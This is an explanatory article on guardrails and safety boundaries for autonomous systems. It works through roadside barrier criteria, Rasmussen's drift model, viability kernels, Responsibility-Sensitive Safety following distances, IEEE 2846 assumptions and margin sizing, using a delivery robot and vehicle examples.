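# Guardrails and Zones of Desirable Behaviour in the Governance of Autonomous Systems

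## What it means to govern by marking a zone

A guardrail is literally a barrier along the edge of a road. Writers on governance use the word more widely, for any structure that marks or enforces the edge of acceptable behaviour and leaves the choices inside that edge to the decision-maker. Engineers and regulators now apply the idea to autonomous systems, including driverless cars, self-flying aircraft, delivery robots, some medical software, and agents built on language models (programs that are trained on large bodies of text and can operate other software as well as write). These systems make many small choices that no person reviews individually. Their designers can try to prescribe each choice in advance, or draw a boundary and let the system choose within it.

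### The roadside barrier

A rail beside a road marks the edge, and drivers steer as they like between the two edges. But a car can hit the rail, so highway authorities also treat it as a hazard. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes*, the report of a task force of US federal and state road officials, describes it as "intrinsically a roadside object that may be struck by an errant vehicle". The task force's test for installing a rail is therefore that hitting it must carry less risk than hitting whatever it shields.

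Road designers consider a barrier only after other options. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guardrail 101* says that the best outcome for a car that leaves the road is to come to rest with nothing in its way, and that a rail belongs where steep slopes, trees or bridge piers rule that out. Under the *Barrier Guide For Low Volume and Low Speed Roads*, written for roads on US federal lands, designers work out how much clear ground a stray car needs, identify the hazards on it and consider ways of correcting them before they evaluate a barrier. The British *Guide to the RRRAP*, a manual for assessing roadside risk, similarly notes that a barrier at a roundabout may be more hazardous than the site was without it.

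For barriers between opposing carriageways the test takes the form of an inequality. The National Academies Press' *Selection and Placement Guidelines for Test Level 2 Through Test Level 5* compares two counts of fatal and serious-injury crashes:

severe cross-median crashes without a barrier ÷ (severe crashes into the barrier + severe crashes that break through it and cross the median) > 1

If the ratio exceeds 1, the barrier is worth installing. In an invented example, a stretch of road would have 10 severe cross-median crashes over a period without a barrier. With one, it would have 6 severe crashes into the barrier and 1 that breaks through. The ratio is 10/7, or about 1.4, so the barrier helps. If there would have been only 5 severe crashes without the barrier, and the other figures stay the same, the ratio is about 0.7 and the barrier does net harm. A Federal Highway Administration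 brochure reports a 97 per cent fall in cross-median crashes after median barriers were installed on rural four-lane freeways. That figure alone cannot show whether the barriers were worth installing, because it leaves out the crashes they caused.

The trade has mostly gone well. Deaths from crashes into guardrails in the United States fell from 568 in 1980 to 302 in 2017, a drop of 47 per cent, while all road deaths fell by 27 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from safer cars, but the guardrails also changed. Before the 1950s, many rails ended in a bent piece of sheet metal, which frequently speared the vehicles that hit it. If the end was poorly anchored, a car that struck the rail within about 30 feet of it could break through and continue into the hazard behind the rail.

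### Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's guardrails

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy in Munich, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, developed the idea of the barrier into a general account of governance in *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI* (Princeton University Press, 2024). They use "guardrails" to mean the outside influences, mainly social ones, that steer a person's decisions. Some affect the information people have, such as a food label or a company's duty to disclose. Others affect how people choose among their options, or how firmly a choice binds them afterwards.

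The argument relies on two features of roadside guardrails. They mark zones of desirable behaviour, whereas a stricter form of governance would push for one right choice. They also differ from a prison wall in that a person who really wants to cross them can climb over. The comparison is a little loose on this second point, because highway engineers design and test the steel rail to stop or turn back a car, even though someone on foot can cross it. A painted edge line, which only warns, would fit the book's idea better. Much later confusion about guardrails comes from using the word both for things that only warn and for things that also block, so it helps to ask which kind a given guardrail is.

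Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write about human decisions. Their book begins with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in which a crew had to choose between following an air traffic controller and following an automated warning, then turns to mortgages, online speech and Wikipedia. They call their field "decision governance", according to *Guardrails*, an event page from the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Gasser once directed. The page refers to four design principles. Janus Boye's summary of a talk by Mayer-Schönberger includes three of them: good guardrails empower the individual, have roots in society, and encourage learning. The fourth is self-restraint, which means limiting how far guardrails reach.

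Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger have serious doubts about technical guardrails. In the same talk, Mayer-Schönberger objected to a chip that would hold a car to the speed limit, because it takes the decision away from the driver; he prefers less intrusive guardrails that a person can still go against. Shelf Awareness' *Guardrails* (2024), a review, quotes the book's warning that relying on technology could lead people to "shed resilience and the capacity to adapt". Fuxreiter's *Book review* (2024) summarises the underlying claim about machine learning, which is that AI works well only if people are content for things to stay as they have been, whereas social guardrails can adapt to unforeseen changes. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger judge a guardrail by which decisions it makes possible, whether it consists of software or of law, and they do not hold that technology is unfit for governing decisions.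 They argue mostly from history and example, and the loss of resilience is more a reasoned worry than a measured effect.

### When the decision-maker is a machine

A guardrail that only warns works differently for machines than for people. A driver who sees a rail on a mountain bend usually understands why it is there. She can judge that a reason for crossing the line, such as a child in the road, outweighs the reason for the line, and she answers for the choice afterwards. The warning relies on her understanding, judgement and accountability. A painted line affects a robot only if its sensors detect the line and its software gives it some weight, and even then the software may not represent the drop beyond it. Fines and shame don't affect the robot directly either, though they do affect the company that runs it.

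For this reason engineers usually build guardrails for machines that block as well as warn. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a design study of software agents, reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action while the system is running. That list does not include plain warning; the closest item is escalation, which passes the decision to someone else. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) uses the word more loosely, counting "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" as guardrails, so a company's written policy and code that cuts a robot's motor would both qualify. Because the two do very different things, a claim that a system "has guardrails" conveys little unless the reader knows which kind.

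The purpose of leaving room to choose also changes when the system is autonomous. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger value a person's freedom partly for its own sake, as an expression of human agency. A delivery robot's freedom needs no such justification. It is useful because designers cannot foresee every blocked pavement, and a robot with several acceptable moves can get round an obstacle that would stop a robot with only one. The objection to the speed-limiting chip, that it takes a decision away from a person, therefore does not apply to a vehicle with no human driver. It applies again when a person shares control. Designers then have to choose between a hard limit, which the operator cannot override, and a soft limit, which resists or warns but can be overridden.

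Blocking also has a drawback. If the edge is in the wrong place, a person can ignore a warning and do the sensible thing, but a machine behind a hard limit is bound by the error until somebody corrects it. Designers therefore have to make judgements in advance that could otherwise be left until the moment of action.

### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions based on what it senses, without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees, and *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, 2026) describes an AI system in its glossary as one that designers intend to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". A learning system changes how it chooses actions in response to data. Some learn only before they enter service. Others keep changing in use, which makes them harder to govern because the system in use is no longer quite the one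 that was tested.

A state is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the task needs. An action is something the system can do next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions over time. The zone of desirable behaviour is the set of states, actions or courses of action within which the system may choose freely. A rule, or rule-based constraint, is a fixed instruction that requires or forbids a specific action when a stated condition holds.

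A small robot might carry parcels along a pavement 2 metres wide, with a wall on one side and the kerb on the other. Two numbers are enough to describe it here: *y*, the distance in metres from the wall to its kerb-side wheels, and *v*, its speed in metres per second.

| Term | Notation | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | s ∈ S | s = (y, v) |
| Action | a ∈ A | For the next second: move 0.3 m towards the wall, hold the line, or move 0.3 m towards the kerb; and slow by 0.4 m/s, hold speed, or speed up by 0.4 m/s. Nine combinations |
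| Next state | s′ = f(s, a, w), with w ∈ W | w is a disturbance, such as sideways slip on wet paving |
| Trajectory | τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) | One run from the depot to a customer's door |
| Autonomous system | a = π(s) | The software π picks the action; no person confirms it |
| Learning system | π₁, π₂, π₃, … | New data from past runs replace one version of π with the next |
| Zone | Z ⊆ S | 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 1.6 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.5 |
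| Permitted actions | P(s) = {a ∈ A : f(s, a, w) ∈ Z for every w ∈ W} | Every move that keeps the robot in Z whatever the slip |
| Rule | If s ∈ C, then a = r (or a ≠ r) | If y > 1.8, move towards the wall and slow down |

Suppose the robot is at y = 1.4 with a speed of 1.2. On dry ground its nine actions lead to a position of 1.1, 1.4 or 1.7 and a speed of 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6. A position of 1.7 or a speed of 1.6 is outside the zone, so the robot may take any of the four remaining actions. The designers let the software choose among these, and it can pick the quickest or the smoothest.

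If the paving is wet, the robot may slip up to 0.25 metres either way. Holding its line at 1.4 metres could then put it at 1.65, over the boundary at 1.6, so only the two actions that move it towards the wall without speeding up are still allowed. The zone is the same size, but uncertainty has halved the number of actions the robot can take. The margin is the distance between the enforced boundary and the point where harm begins, which here is the 0.4 metres between the boundary and the kerb at 2.0.

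A guardrail that only warns would signal whenever the robot's action lay outside P(s), but leave the action unchanged. One that blocks would replace that action with one in P(s). Both check only one second ahead, which may be too short because a fast robot can be inside the zone now and have no way to remain there three seconds later.

Some limits apply to trajectories and cannot be checked from a single state. One example is "Ring no doorbell more than twice in one run", because the first and third rings at the same door may look identical. Engineers can often make such a limit checkable from a single state by adding a counter to the state. But states grow quickly this way, and a twenty-dimensional zone is much harder to picture than a two-dimensional one that anyone could draw on paper.

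### Drift towards the boundary

Safety science had a theory of zones well before anyone applied the word "guardrail" to AI. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to describe work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it leads to an accident if the crossing is irreversible.

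Inside the space, people try out many ways of getting the job done. Rasmussen compared these small local variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes work away from economic failure and towards efficiency, while workers drift away from overload and towards least effort. Both pressures are steady and point roughly towards the remaining boundary, so work is likely to migrate systematically towards it, even though no one intends any harm.

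He read several disasters in this way, including the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. At Zeebrugge, people in different parts of the shipping business had each cut costs or saved time in their own area, whether cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling or docking, and none of them could see the whole operation. Several layers of protection can make this worse. When one defence fails and the others hold, nothing visible happens, so nobody repairs it, and cost pressure wears down all the defences. An ordinary mistake is then enough to cause an accident.

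Rasmussen's remedies also apply to the design of zones. Widening the margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use up the extra room, and it can do harm if it makes the final loss of control more abrupt. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people who work near it, and let them practise coping there. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin, which is likely to erode in unpredictable ways.

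Rasmussen's model is a synthesis of accident investigations and field studies. Investigators choose their accidents after the fact, so organisations that drifted and then recovered do not enter the sample. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned the model into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This shows that the account is coherent, because the assumed pressures do generate the drift, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions cannot be independent evidence for them.

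Applying this to machines is an inference, though a fairly strong one. In Rasmussen's firms the pressure for efficiency came from budgets and bosses, whereas in a robot that learns to shorten its delivery times, efficiency is an explicit quantity that the software maximises. If the fastest way of working lies outside the zone, the best permitted way will usually lie on its edge, and a well-trained robot will spend much of its time there. Small errors in placing the boundary then matter a good deal. The people around the robot also remain under the older kind of pressure, and an operator tired of slow deliveries can ask for the limit to be raised from 1.6 to 1.7.

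### The York objection

Rasmussen's advice was to make the boundary visible. John McDermid and others at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York doubt that this is possible for much of modern AI. Their white paper, *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, appeared in December 2024, and the University of York's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), questions whether the popular talk of guardrails is over-simplistic. Everyone can see the edge of a road, but a large AI model works in a space of so many dimensions that nobody can see where acceptable behaviour ends. Engineers can also measure the strength of a steel rail, but nobody has a comparable measure for an AI guardrail, so the metaphor makes AI safeguards sound more solid than they have been shown to be.

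The first part seems right for many systems, as the delivery robot illustrates. Its zone was easy to draw because two numbers described its state. If the robot had one small colour camera, 640 pixels by 480, a single image would contain 921,600 numbers. A boundary in that space separates the images in which it is safe to proceed from those in which it is not, but no engineer can plot it. For a language model, people may even disagree about which outputs belong on which side.

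Road and AI guardrails do differ in how well their strength is defined, but less sharply than it seems. The standard US crash test provides a definite, repeatable measure by driving a vehicle into the rail at 100 kilometres per hour and an angle of 25 degrees, which represents the practical worst case. Yet when the Federal Highway Administration task force reviewed 161 mostly severe crashes into rail ends, it found weaknesses that the older test programme did not specifically address, including side impacts and high-energy hits at a shallow angle. Because the sample was skewed towards bad outcomes, it could not show how common such failures are, but it does show that a test establishes a rail's strength only under the tested conditions. Road engineers at least know what those conditions were, while the York authors complain that people who speak of AI guardrails often do not.

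*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text, and a guard, itself a computer program, that checks each output. It shows that such a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm, since one could feed it any text and see whether the guard blocks it, and anyone who had the algorithm could use it as the guard. For some precisely stated policies no such algorithm exists, so better engineering cannot deliver both guarantees.

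Under the theorem, engineers can still enforce particular policies exactly, such as a ban on outputs over a certain length. A guard that blocks everything also meets half of the standard, but it makes the system useless. The theorem gives no estimate of how often real guards err, and the paper expressly declines to conclude that guardrails are ineffective. The paper also points out that a guardrail could stop every unsafe output and still create risk through what it excludes.

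McDermid and his colleagues answer the objection by keeping "guardrail" as a familiar label and putting specific risk controls behind it. They borrow from safety engineering, where practitioners rank controls in a hierarchy. Instead of saying that the delivery robot has guardrails, one would list its controls: a sensor that detects the kerb, a governor that caps the speed, and a person who can stop the machine remotely. Each control addresses a particular hazard, and an engineer can test it and say under what conditions it worked.

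## Choosing what to bound and where to draw the line

The controls listed for the delivery robot bound different things. The kerb sensor limits its position and the governor limits its speed, but neither restricts which streets it works in or whether it goes out in snow. A designer can bound the conditions in which a system operates, its physical state, its individual actions, or its behaviour over a whole run. Each kind of boundary depends on something the system can measure, and none prevents every kind of harm.

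### Operating conditions and places

The widest boundary is the operational design domain, the places and conditions engineers designed the system for. For a driverless car, it might be dual carriageways in daylight, at up to 100 km/h and without snow. A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer has to describe: geographic limits, the road's type, condition and speed limit, weather, lighting, and other traffic.

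The manufacturer therefore draws this line and has a good deal of freedom in how to word it. *ADS IWG*, GlobalAutoRegs' record of the working group's plans, includes a common taxonomy for describing these domains among the topics that the original regulations do not address. Without one, two manufacturers could both exclude heavy rain but mean different amounts of it.

Each condition must also be one the car can detect while driving. The car can identify the type of road from a map and its satellite position. Fog is harder to detect, because a dirty lens also reduces how far a camera can see. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a manual from the York centre, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask engineers to show that the system recognises the edge of its domain and stays sufficiently safe if it ends up outside. This kind of boundary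 does not prevent harm inside the domain, where a car on a permitted road in perfect weather can still drive into the car ahead.

A geofence is a boundary around a location, which a system usually checks by satellite positioning. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat designed geofences for a quarry with driverless haulers and tested them in Volvo's simulators. Static fences surround places such as the loading point, which only one hauler may occupy at a time. Periodic fences stop traffic during a site visit. A conditional fence opens only if a condition is met, such as a hauler having matched its speed to the platoon it is about to join. Dynamic fences move with the machines.

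Dynamic fences exist because checking location alone misses many hazards. In one simulated failure, a hauler with faulty brakes arrived too fast at the loading zone. A fixed fence would have let it in because it was supposed to go there. The designers had the system block the surrounding area and order the other haulers to drive away. They also added site cameras because satellite positioning was too imprecise for the loading point.

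A geofence can warn or block, and its owner can switch between the two. The drone maker DJI used to stop its aircraft from entering restricted zones in the United States, such as those over airports and nuclear power plants. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps would show these as "Enhanced Warning Zones", using data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* explained that the app still displays a warning but no longer stops the pilot. The FAA's map therefore replaced DJI's, and pilots now decide whether to enter a zone.

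### States, actions and whole runs

Most engineering limits apply to physical quantities such as speed, height, the distance to an obstacle, or the temperature of a battery. Sensors can measure these many times a second, and a separate device can check them independently of the software that chose the action. However, a limit cannot account for anything the state description leaves out. The delivery robot's state description, for example, includes its position and speed but not the grip of its tyres or a child about to step off a doorstep.

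Limits on single actions are easier to check, because the system knows the proposed action before carrying it out. A drug pump can refuse any dose above a fixed amount, and a software agent's tool permissions work in a similar way. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses an action limit to classify manoeuvres, counting any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre (IEEE, 2022). Action limits miss harm that builds up and harm that depends on context. Ten permitted doses in one afternoon can poison a patient, and braking at 3 m/s² is harmless on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry two metres behind.

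A limit on trajectories can catch harm that builds up over time. It might cap the total dose over 24 hours, or require a planned path to keep clear of every obstacle for the next five seconds. The system needs a record of what it has done and a prediction of what will happen next. The prediction can be wrong, and a five-second check does not cover harm that occurs later.

How early the harm shows also determines where a control can be placed. In the white paper on guardrails, McDermid and his colleagues at York separate extrinsic controls, which act on an AI component from outside, from intrinsic ones, which have to be part of the component. Their example of an extrinsic control is one that maintains a drone's margin above its stalling speed. Airspeed falls measurably before the wing stalls, so a simple monitor has time to intervene, regardless of why the AI slowed down. Their example for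 intrinsic controls is an AI system that recommends drug doses. By the time a patient's condition reveals that a dose was harmful, the drug is already in the bloodstream, so a monitor that watches for harm can report it but not prevent it.

The distinction is less clear-cut than the two examples suggest. A pump's maximum dose is an extrinsic control that catches gross errors well, but it cannot ensure that a dose below the maximum suits the patient. The model that recommends the dose has to determine that. An extrinsic control is practical if some measurable sign of trouble appears early enough for a separate device to act on it.

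### Why the safe set is not enough

Even a perfectly measured state can mislead. Suppose a vehicle travels towards a wall at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, cannot steer round it, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking:

v² ÷ 2b = 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with maximum braking of 5 m/s² cannot avoid hitting a wall 30 metres ahead. Even if it brakes fully, it reaches the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least 40 metres from the wall. A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle has hit anything would still detect no problem at 30 metres.

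The safe set contains every state that meets the safety condition now. If *x* is the distance to the wall, it is every state with x ≥ 0. The viability kernel is the part of the safe set from which some available action can keep the system safe from then on. For a safe set K:

Viab(K) = {s ∈ K : some course of action starting at s stays in K at all later times}

For the vehicle this works out as x ≥ v²/2b. The kernel begins 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. A single fixed distance cannot describe it, because a line at 40 metres would be needlessly strict for slow traffic and would leave fast traffic too little room to stop.

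The idea comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976. He tried to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book on biology, *Chance and Necessity*, into mathematics. He represented chance as a rule that allows many possible futures from each state, and necessity as the requirement that the system always stay within a given set. Aubin had living things and economies in mind as much as machines. The kernel may fill the whole set, so that every starting point can be kept viable, or it may be empty, so that every possible future eventually breaks the constraint. He also defined a stricter invariance kernel, the states from which all possible futures stay inside the set, which is the relevant one when nobody is controlling the system.

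Terminology varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of safe control, uses "constraint set" for the states that meet the condition now and "safe set" only for a set in which the system can remain. Its maximal safe set is the viability kernel. A claim that a robot "stays in the safe set" can therefore be much stronger in one paper than in another.

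Engineers can check such a set by examining only its edge, rather than following every possible future. This follows from a theorem of Mitio Nagumo, which the tutorial gives in a version for controlled systems. At each point on the edge, some available action must make the system move along the edge or back inside. The vehicle passes this test on the curve x = v²/2b, because full braking there keeps it on the curve until it stops at the wall. It fails at the edge of the plain safe set, because at x = 0 with any forward speed, no action can prevent it from going through the wall.

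For more complicated systems, a computer can find the kernel by reachability analysis. The Hamilton-Jacobi method assigns each state the smallest clearance the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from there. The kernel consists of the states where this value is zero or more. The vehicle at 30 metres has a value of 30 − 40 = −10, because it would need another ten metres even if it acted as well as possible.

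Wang and colleagues use a small car on a race track as their running example. Its state has five dimensions, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. For systems of this size, the numerical method gives the closest approximation to the true kernel, provided that engineers have the equations of motion. The computation required rises steeply with each added dimension. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10 billion cells for five dimensions and 10²⁰ for ten. Above a handful of dimensions, engineers simplify the model, use other constructions such as control barrier functions, or train a neural network to approximate the answer.

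### A safe following distance, term by term

Unlike a wall, a car in front moves and can brake, and the driver behind cannot control how hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, addressed this by making the assumptions about other drivers explicit. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

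"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), rules out absolute safety as a goal. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. The only certain way to avoid being hit would be to stay in the car park. RSS instead draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. An RSS car should never cause an accident, and should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. The best known of the model's five common-sense rules is not to hit someone from behind, and others cover cutting in, right of way and poor visibility.

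For two cars going the same way, the worst case that RSS allows for runs as follows. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, and it may even be speeding up during that time. Then it brakes at some minimum rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars do not touch at any point in this sequence:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b_r − v_f² ÷ 2b_f

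Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the minimum braking it will then apply, and b_f is the maximum braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

In one example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during the response, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres, plus ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres from its acceleration, and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31² ÷ 8, or about 120.1 metres, to stop. The front car covers 30² ÷ 16 = 56.25 metres before it stops. The required gap is therefore 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

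The formula compares only the cars' stopping points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so if their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must keep within the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If the rear car always does this, and the front car never reverses or brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rear car never hits it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of the model, used a theorem prover to establish that the model is both safe and optimal along the direction of travel.

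This holds only under the assumed values, and small changes in them move the line a long way. In the table, both cars stay at 30 m/s and one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Response takes 1 second, instead of 0.5 | 103 m |
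| Front car could stop dead | 135 m |

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assuming that the rear car brakes harder can halve the required following distance, even if the formula, the proof and the road stay the same. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply with RSS while one's cars keep twice the distance of the other's. Anyone judging how cautious an RSS car is needs to know its parameters first.

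Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very large value for the front car's braking makes the guarantee cover more cases, but in the limit the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and normal traffic becomes impossible. They argue that regulation should set the values because the values define what one driver may assume about another.

### Who chooses the numbers

Designers set boundaries using hazard analysis, physics, reachability computation, data on human behaviour, and social or legal judgement. Most boundaries combine several of these, and the most important choice is often in the least technical part.

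In hazard analysis, safety engineers list what could go wrong and set limits to prevent it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a systematic method in which engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a specification for safe operation that addresses each one. The method takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, because that depends on how people perceive risk, how they weigh new risks against benefits, and questions of ethics and law. Engineers can trace a speed limit back to a hazard, but someone else has to decide how much of the hazard may remain. The analysis may not give exact values for the limits either. In the quarry, Javed and colleagues put a yellow range around each hauler, where it slows or stops for an obstacle, and a red range, where it makes an emergency stop. They found reasonable values for these ranges by testing the trade-offs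 in simulation.

Even limits derived from physics, which looks like the least arguable source, depend on an engineer's judgement. The formula for stopping distance, v²/2b, is fixed, but the braking deceleration *b* depends on tyres, load and road surface, so an engineer has to choose whether to assume dry asphalt or wet leaves. Reachability computation has the same weakness on a larger scale. The computer finds the kernel of the model it is given, and the engineer decides what that model includes and which disturbances the system must withstand.

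Data on human behaviour can replace some of these guesses, though using it requires others. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) took values from almost three hours of drone recordings of weekday traffic on a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2.0 m/s², and they used this maximum as the bound.

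At 50 km/h, with the other assumptions of the worked example unchanged, the required following distance is about 23 metres if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², but only about 1.5 metres if it brakes at 2.0 m/s². (The RSS formula assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so the second figure comes from tracing the two cars' motions directly.) A gap of 1.5 metres at that speed would be reckless, because cars can brake much harder than 2.0 m/s² and sometimes do. Certad and colleagues show that the method works, and they warn that some of their values rest on too few cases. But the recording evidently contains no emergency stop, so the maximum braking taken from it describes only ordinary driving.

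*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic movements, estimates RSS values such as maximum braking from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles. It aims to avoid the excessive caution of fixed thresholds and to account for wet roads, heavy vehicles and local habits. Adjusting to wet roads is clearly sensible, but adjusting to habits is more doubtful, because where everyone follows too closely, that will look normal in the data.

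Someone eventually has to judge what is acceptable. RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study that restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls these notions "fundamentally *social*" because they refer to what a particular society accepts. Legislators and courts can make that judgement openly. Germany's rules for automated vehicles, for example, settle one of the values in the RSS formula by allowing designers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Some laws instead compare the system with a careful human driver.

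### What IEEE 2846 settles

In IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, manufacturers, suppliers, universities and governments tried to agree on the assumptions. The standard specifies which movements of other road users a designer must limit in a set of common driving situations. For a car following another, the designer must assume some maximum braking by the car in front. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed, changes of direction and response time. The assumptions should cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

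The standard does not supply the values or define what counts as a pass in a given situation, and the possible values vary widely. A companion review of 30 technical documents found maximum walking speeds of 1.8 m/s in one laboratory study and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s for people crossing at junctions outside the crossing. Someone 3 metres from a car's path would reach it in about 1.7 seconds at the lower speed and about a quarter of a second at the higher. A car that allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive past an occupied pavement, but one that allowed only for the lower speed would not be ready for a child running after a ball.

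IEEE's overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, which seems overstated because the standard doesn't specify the numbers. It does keep designers from overlooking a variable, and it gives regulators a list of questions to ask them. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from 2024, describes ways to find and validate values, and it carries the same disclaimer.

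### Sizing the margin

Since IEEE 2846 leaves out perception errors, designers have to allow for them separately, in the margin. The vehicle approaching the wall had a calculated stopping distance of 40 metres. If its speed reading could be 0.5 m/s too low, its true speed could be 20.5 m/s, and it would need 42 metres. If the road may also be wet, and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the distance rises to about 52.5 metres. A delay of half a second between detection and braking adds a little over 10 metres, and an error of 1 metre in the measured distance adds 1 more. The boundary should then be about 64 metres from the wall.

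This breakdown shows where money is best spent. A more precise distance sensor would save at most 1 metre, while halving the delay would save about 5. Delay matters even more in traffic. In the following-distance example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 4.7 metres to the required gap. Engineers who move part of a car's driving software to a remote computer therefore have to include network delay in the response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to that case.

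Adding up the worst cases is the cautious method. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all be at their worst together, so a designer can justify a smaller total by accepting a small probability that the margin is too thin. This does not work for errors with a common cause. Rain can blur the camera and reduce the tyres' grip at the same time, so the designer should add those two allowances in full. Delay should also be added in full, because it always reduces the margin.

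A margin that is too wide also causes problems, some of which affect safety. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s carries about 2,450 cars an hour with 39-metre gaps, but about 1,280 with 79-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Other cars are likely to move into a long gap, and each one that does makes the gap unsafe again.

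Margins can also accumulate when different teams each add their own. The delivery robot may use the strip between 0.8 and 1.6 metres from the wall. On wet paving, its software already rejects any move that a slip of 0.25 metres could carry over either line, so it can aim only for positions between 1.05 and 1.35. It moves sideways in steps of 0.3 metres, and from every position in the zone at least one of its moves leads into that range. If another engineer, unaware of this check, allows for the same slip again by moving the outer line in from 1.6 to 1.35, the robot can aim only for positions between 1.05 and 1.10. From 1.2 metres, its three moves lead to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, all of which are forbidden. Even a robot that starts at 1.05 may slip to 1.2 a second later. No starting position now guarantees that a moving robot will stay within the lines, so the viability kernel for a moving robot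 is empty, and the robot has to stop on the pavement. A stationary robot may be a hazard to a wheelchair user who has to go round it in the road.

### Boundaries learned from data

Some boundaries are too complicated to derive from equations, and much of the recent work estimates them from data. Conformal prediction, a common statistical method, turns past prediction errors into a margin. Suppose engineers have recorded how far the system's prediction was from what happened in each of 99 past runs. They sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest. If the next run is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its error will be no larger than this. If the chosen error is 12 centimetres, they place the boundary 12 centimetres inside the predicted edge of harm. The method requires no theory of why the errors occur or how they are distributed.

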